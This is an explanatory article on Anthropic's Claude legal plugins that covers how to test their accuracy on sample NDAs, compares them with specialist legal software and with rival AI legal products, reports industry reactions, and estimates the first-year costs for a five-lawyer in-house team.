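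The more faulty NDAs the trial includes, the more precisely the team can estimate how often Claude misses faults. If Claude finds all 60 added faults, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of faults like these. With only 20 faulty NDAs, a perfect result would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 14%. Real faults may also be subtler than the ones the lawyer invented.

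For longer contracts, a smaller trial is more practical. Ten signed vendor contracts with twelve subjects in each would give 120 ratings to compare, provided a lawyer has already decided the right colour for each. The team should include some contracts with missing clauses as well as some with bad clauses.

The team can reuse the documents whenever Anthropic releases a new model or somebody edits the playbook. But if the team rewrites a rule because Claude failed on one NDA, it proves little if Claude then handles that NDA correctly. The team should set aside another 20 or so NDAs and test the new rule on those.

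## How does it compare with existing legal software?

Before February 2026, legal teams could already buy software for nearly everything the plugin does. Four kinds of product overlap with it:

- Contract-review assistants, such as Spellbook and LegalOn, check contracts against a playbook and propose redlines.
- CLM software, such as Ironclad and Agiloft, stores a company's contracts and tracks each one from the first request to renewal.
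- Legal AI assistants, such as Harvey, Legora and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, help with research, drafting and large sets of documents.
- Research databases, such as Westlaw and Lexis, contain court decisions, statutes and commentary.

*Claude Legal Plugin Explained* (Pajkovic, 2026), on Spellbook's website, compares Spellbook with Claude. *Claude for Legal Explained* (Policarpio, 2026), by LegalOn's communications manager, compares LegalOn with Claude. The articles obviously favour Spellbook and LegalOn, but they should be reliable about what those two products include.

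| Task | February plugin | Added in May or October 2026 | Specialist software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting NDAs | A colour for each NDA and a list of faults | May: routing to the right approver | LegalOn: sorts incoming requests by type and urgency |
| Playbook review | Comparison with a text file the company writes | May: a setup interview. October: a board of departures from the playbook | LegalOn: ready-made positions. Spellbook: comparison with market terms |
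| Redlining in Word | Wording for a lawyer to copy | May: tracked changes | Spellbook and LegalOn: redlines in Word |
| Contract storage and tracking | A search of connected systems | May: a renewal register and an Ironclad connector. October: a board of open matters | Ironclad and Agiloft: a central store of contracts |
| Approvals and signature | A suggested approval route, if the company has connected its CLM software | May: sending contracts for signature. October: sending exceptions to an approver | Ironclad and Agiloft: set approval steps |
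| Legal research | General knowledge, with advice to check a database | May: connectors to CoCounsel and public case law. October: citation checks | Westlaw and Lexis: current law. CoCounsel: AI research using Westlaw |
| Routine replies | Drafts from the company's templates | May: a workflow for data requests. October: a tool for taking in colleagues' requests | LegalOn: an assistant for colleagues' questions |

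### Reviewing and redlining contracts

A company without a playbook will get more out of LegalOn than out of Anthropic's plugin on the first day. LegalOn's lawyers have prepared more than 10,000 issues to look for, across over 50 types of contract, while Anthropic's sample playbook covers six kinds of clause. In the earlier example, Northfield had to write its own entry on insurance, but with LegalOn it might only have to check one. Someone would still need to decide whether LegalOn's positions suit the company.

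Spellbook can also compare a clause with market terms, using more than 20 million contracts and over 2,300 benchmark standards. Anthropic's plugins have no market data. If Northfield's lawyers don't know whether a cap of six months' fees is normal for payroll software, they won't find the answer in their own playbook. Publicly available data, such as Common Paper's, helps with ordinary software subscriptions, but there may be none for a more unusual contract.

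LegalOn also advertises its speed. In its own test, it took 2.3 seconds per contract and Claude Opus 4.6 took 40.4. The difference matters little to a lawyer who then spends ten minutes checking the result. Over 1,000 contracts, it adds up to about 11 hours, but Claude could do most of that work overnight.

A more useful advantage of LegalOn is that the whole team works from one central playbook. Claude users can get close to this with a shared folder, but the newer commercial plugin still saves its practice profile on one person's computer.

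In February, specialist products were clearly better for working in Word, but Claude can now make tracked changes there too. According to Pajkovic, it does so only when the lawyer runs the review in the Word sidebar, and the same command in Cowork produces a memo instead.

Anthropic also added a connector to Definely, which checks a contract's definitions and cross-references, and traces how an edit affects other clauses. It could help catch the mismatched "Service Fees" in the earlier example. Definely requires a separate subscription.

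### Storing, approving and signing contracts

The February plugin didn't store contracts, so `/vendor-check` could miss an agreement that nobody had filed. Contract lifecycle management software works better for this if the company puts every contract through it, because the legal team then has one place to look.

Claude can now use contract management systems instead of competing with them. Through the Ironclad connector, a lawyer can ask questions about the company's contracts in plain language, and Ironclad limits the results to what that lawyer is allowed to see. The Docusign connector can find renewal dates and manage an agreement from drafting to signature.

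A company with no CLM software can use the commercial plugin's renewal register and the October matter board. The board takes engagement letters, emails or spreadsheets and shows each matter's owner, next step and next deadline. Policarpio's criticism in June that Claude had no central view of a legal team's matters is therefore partly out of date. LegalOn also reports how long matters take and how much work each lawyer has, but Anthropic's description of the board doesn't mention anything similar.

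A company can set up CLM software so that a contract can't go out for signature until the right person approves it. Claude can only recommend an approver or send that person an exception, so a sales manager could still sign the contract without approval. A company that has trouble with unauthorised signatures needs a control outside Claude.

### Research and routine replies

Westlaw and Lexis are still necessary for a difficult question about current law, but Claude can now reach some of the same material.

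Anthropic's May connector to CoCounsel gives Claude access to Westlaw-based research, including KeyCite, which shows how later decisions have treated a case. Companies need a CoCounsel subscription to use it. The May list of connectors didn't include Lexis, so Lexis customers may want to check Anthropic's current directory before relying on a connection.

Some sources are cheaper. The Free Law Project's connector searches millions of American court opinions. Legal Data Hunter covers more than 160 jurisdictions and includes EU law, so it would be more useful for Ms Claes's data request. Without a research connector, the newer plugins mark citations "[verify]" because those citations come from what the model learned in training.

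Harvey, Legora and CoCounsel make more sense for complex work than for sorting NDAs. OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that customers use Harvey for work ranging from litigation to mergers, and to turn large amounts of information into legal documents. A company that buys one of the three for its acquisitions could also try it on vendor contracts, but the contracts alone would rarely justify the purchase.

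The plugin covers more types of routine reply than specialist contract software does. Spellbook, for example, is for commercial contracts and doesn't handle litigation, so Northfield couldn't use it to run a litigation hold. But many companies already keep a folder of standard letters, and someone who sends two hold notices a year may not need Claude to fill them in.

### The argument in February 2026

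Buyers and vendors disagreed about the plugin as soon as they noticed it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) collected their views on 4 February. (Its sister business, Bloomberg Law, sells competing tools.)

Mark Allen, who directs legal operations at Zillow, thought legal teams might save money. Many large companies already pay for Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, and the legal department can build on that subscription without using its own technology budget. He said some specialist products added little to the underlying model: "You pay a lot of money for glorified prompts."

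The plugin consists of prompts, so Allen's criticism applies to it too, except that it is free. Its release showed that a vendor can't charge much for prompts alone. But several specialist products beat Claude in the tests described earlier, so some vendors are probably selling more than prompts, although the products' makers ran most of those tests.

Sheena Ferrari, who had led legal operations at Fitbit, Zendesk and Snap, doubted that the savings would be so clear. She expected to have to hire someone to set the plugin up fully, and thought specialist vendors had more and better integrations. She was right about setup, which was still among customers' most common complaints in October.

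Her argument about integrations is weaker now because Anthropic has added more than 60 legal connectors since the May release. But vendors spent millions of dollars building their integrations, as Ferrari pointed out, and customers who use those products through Claude usually still have to pay for them.

Jenn McCarron, a former head of legal operations at Netflix, was more impressed by the plugin's functions. She said other vendors could sort NDAs, but few of America's 500 largest companies used this feature, and not every contract vendor could compare a document with a playbook. She objected that Cowork helped individual employees instead of the whole department. "It's not a platform," she said. McCarron had an interest in the comparison because she had co-founded a contract technology company, Contracts.ai.

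McCarron's description fit the February version well. Company-wide plugins and shared artifacts have since made Claude more like a platform, but a legal department that wants a complete record of its contracts still needs another system for that.

Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, said the release did "nothing to change our strategy". Investors seem to have agreed, as their valuation of Harvey rose from $8 billion at the plugin's release to $11 billion in March, according to YesPress' *AI Legal Tech Players Compared* (2026). By May, though, Weinberg was talking about Anthropic differently. ComplexDiscovery's *Claude for Legal arrives, and the legal AI stack gets re-segmented overnight* quotes him as saying that Harvey was "prepared to compete" with the companies that make AI models and had long expected to.

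Agiloft's chief product officer, Andy Wishart, said the additions didn't make Anthropic a direct competitor. He expected the plugin to be a first version, followed by more from Anthropic and perhaps from OpenAI or Microsoft. All three released more legal tools within nine months. The plugins still don't replace a contract lifecycle management (CLM) system, so he remains mostly right about competition, although the renewal register now does a small part of the same job.

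### Competitors that became partners

Thomson Reuters' shares fell after the plugin's release. Later in February, the company presented a version of CoCounsel that it had rebuilt with Anthropic's software for making agents. In May it connected CoCounsel to Claude, so a lawyer can start in either product and use the other. In August it launched its own legal model (Gillin, 2026, *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work*), and it is now Anthropic's competitor as well as its customer and supplier.

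Harvey uses Claude models, and its connector makes some of Harvey's analysis available inside Claude. Ironclad and Docusign also provided connectors in May, and Legora added one later.

Mark Pike of Anthropic called the May release "a better together story" in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026). Definely's chief executive called working with Anthropic a big step towards the future of contract review, according to Global Legal Post's *Anthropic extends legal reach with launch of 12 Claude practice area plugins*.

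Anthropic's partners have good reasons to be polite. Rudy DeFelice, who advises corporate legal teams at the consultancy Harbor, told Bloomberg Government that Anthropic's features now obviously overlap with those of legal companies that build on Claude. A vendor that refuses to connect its product to Claude may lose customers who want to work there, but connecting makes it easier for customers to spend their day in Claude and perhaps notice that they no longer need the vendor's own AI.

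The plugin is probably less of a threat to Thomson Reuters or Ironclad than to a company that only reviews contracts. Claude can already compare a contract with a playbook, but it still needs the legal material in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw and the contracts stored in Ironclad, and a model upgrade won't supply either.

### What it would cost a team of five

Ferrari described the decision as "build-versus-buy". Building requires software, which costs $1,200 a year for five standard Team seats, and lawyers' time, which costs more.

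Suppose an hour of a Northfield lawyer's time costs the company $150, including benefits and overheads. The hours below are rough first-year estimates, which a company should replace with its own.

| | Northfield already has a playbook | Northfield has to write one |
|---|---|---|
| Converting or writing the playbook | 8 hours | 60 hours |
| Testing it on past contracts | 12 hours | 30 hours |
| Connecting systems and training five lawyers | 10 hours | 20 hours |
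| Upkeep during the year | 12 hours | 48 hours |
| Total time | 42 hours | 158 hours |
| Cost of that time | $6,300 | $23,700 |
| Five Claude seats | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| First-year total | $7,500 | $24,900 |

The seats account for 16% of the total if Northfield has a playbook and about 5% if it doesn't. A large company that already pays for Claude would save the $1,200, as Allen suggested, but would still have to do the rest of the work. The newer plugins' short setup interview hardly affects the total. Hiring a full-time employee, as Ferrari thought she might have to, would cost far more than everything in the table combined.

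The estimate also leaves out subscriptions to connected products such as Ironclad, Docusign and CoCounsel. If Northfield would have to buy CLM software just to make `/vendor-check` work properly, the estimate should include that cost.

The price of a specialist product is harder to estimate. Spellbook charges per person according to team size and doesn't publish its rates, and LegalOn asks interested companies to book a demonstration. Northfield can instead work out the most it should be willing to pay.

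A vendor's product will also take time to set up. Pajkovic describes Spellbook as needing "no implementation", but says Spellbook's staff take one to two weeks to build a customer's playbook. Northfield's lawyers would have to tell them which terms the company accepts and check the result. Suppose using a vendor's product reduces the playbook work from 60 hours to 40, connection and training from 20 to 10, and upkeep from 48 to 24. Testing stays at 30 hours, because Northfield should test a paid product just as carefully.

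Northfield would then spend 104 hours instead of 158. The 54 hours saved are worth $8,100, and cancelling Claude would save another $1,200, for a total of $9,300, or $155 per lawyer per month. If the two products work equally well, Northfield should buy only if the vendor charges less than that. From the second year, Northfield would save only 24 hours of upkeep and the cost of the Claude seats, or $80 per lawyer per month.

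But the products may not work equally well. If a specialist tool saves each lawyer one more hour a month than Claude does, it is worth another $150 per lawyer per month. That would roughly double the first-year limit and almost triple the later one. Timing both products on the same contracts for a week could be more useful than a long negotiation over the subscription. Spellbook's free seven-day trial is long enough for this test.

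Tommie Tavares-Ferreira of the legal staffing company Lawtrades called the May release "a clear win" for in-house teams that are short of money. She compared it to a Swiss army knife, which "is great until you need to slice a steak". A team with a few vendor contracts a month and a steady flow of privacy questions will probably do better with Claude than with a specialist product. A specialist product would be easier to justify if four of Northfield's five lawyers spent all day negotiating contracts.

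### Rival products from Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft

Anthropic's legal plugins now compete with products from other large AI companies as well as with specialist software. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes Microsoft as the fourth large AI company to build a legal product in five months, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Much like Anthropic's February plugin, the other three companies' products combine instructions for legal tasks with connectors to existing legal software. Amazon added a fifth legal product at the end of November.

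| Product | Launched | Main attraction for an in-house team | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's legal plugins | January and May | Instructions that the team can read and change | Customers on any paid Claude plan |
| OpenAI's Astra for Law | 17 September | Research in American law | ChatGPT Enterprise customers, on request |
| Microsoft's Copilot for Legal | 15 October | Contract work inside Word | All Microsoft Copilot customers |
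| Amazon's legal tools for AWS Quick | 30 November | A contract workflow linked to many other products | Customers on any Quick plan, as a preview |

Astra for Law is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model with legal instructions and a search index. The index covers American cases, statutes, regulations and court rules across more than 230 million web addresses, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*. The lack of such an index was the February plugin's most obvious gap for research. In OpenAI's test, the index raised the share of correct answers from 38.7% to only 54%, so lawyers still have to check the results.

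OpenAI first offered Astra for Law only to selected firms. *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) announced that every ChatGPT Enterprise customer can request access since 17 November. Legal research is of limited use for Northfield's contract reviews, because whether to accept a six-month liability cap is mainly a business decision. OpenAI also made ChatGPT for Word generally available on the day it launched Astra for Law, which makes ChatGPT a more direct competitor for redlining.

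Copilot for Legal is closer to the plugin's original purpose. Microsoft built more than 20 legal skills for it, including reviewing agreements against a playbook and proposing tracked edits. Copilot can also extract deadlines from a set of contracts and work out which terms are still in force after later amendments. If Northfield had amended a contract with Tallow twice and lost track of the current liability cap, Copilot could help find it.

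Ambrogi sees Word as Microsoft's main advantage, because lawyers already work in it. Anthropic has narrowed that advantage with its own add-in, but a company whose staff already have Copilot may be able to start without buying another AI subscription.

Microsoft reports that more than 1,800 people in its early-access programme generated nearly 100,000 edits with Copilot and kept about seven in ten. That is only about 55 edits per person over six months, so many users were probably just trying it out. The share of edits kept also doesn't show how many bad clauses Copilot missed, because it only covers edits Copilot made.

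Amazon had introduced Amazon Quick for Legal by July, according to The Lawxy Times' *Amazon Enters Legal Tech Market With AI-Powered Tool* (2026). Amazon's later release, in November, covers contract drafting and negotiation, litigation preparation and regulatory tracking. Li (2026) notes in *Amazon Web Services rolls out AI agents for lawyers* that lawyers still decide whether to accept contract terms and that the system has audit trails and permission controls.

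With AWS Quick's Contract Lifecycle plugin, lawyers negotiate in Word and approve every reply to the other side. Amazon released its own document editor on the same day as the plugin, and agents can make tracked edits in it (Thakkar, 2026, *AWS Quick’s new AI-native productivity tools transform how work gets done*), but the plugin still relies on Word. The legal features have no separate price. *AWS Quick legal launch pitches privilege assessment without accuracy figures* (Robinson, 2026) notes that Amazon's guide generally advises against using preview features for critical work. Northfield should probably wait for the finished version before using it on live contracts.

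Many legal vendors are connecting to all of these products. Harvey, Legora, Thomson Reuters and NetDocuments, which stores lawyers' documents, all have links with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Ironclad connects to both Claude and ChatGPT (Ambrogi, 2026, *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal*), so a company that keeps its contracts in Ironclad can switch between the two without moving the contracts.

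ComplexDiscovery warns that teaching Claude a team's positions will make Claude harder to leave. The time lawyers spend learning the product and adjusting its instructions does make switching harder, but the playbook is an ordinary text file. Northfield could give the same file to Copilot or ChatGPT, run either tool on the same test contracts, and compare the results with Claude's.
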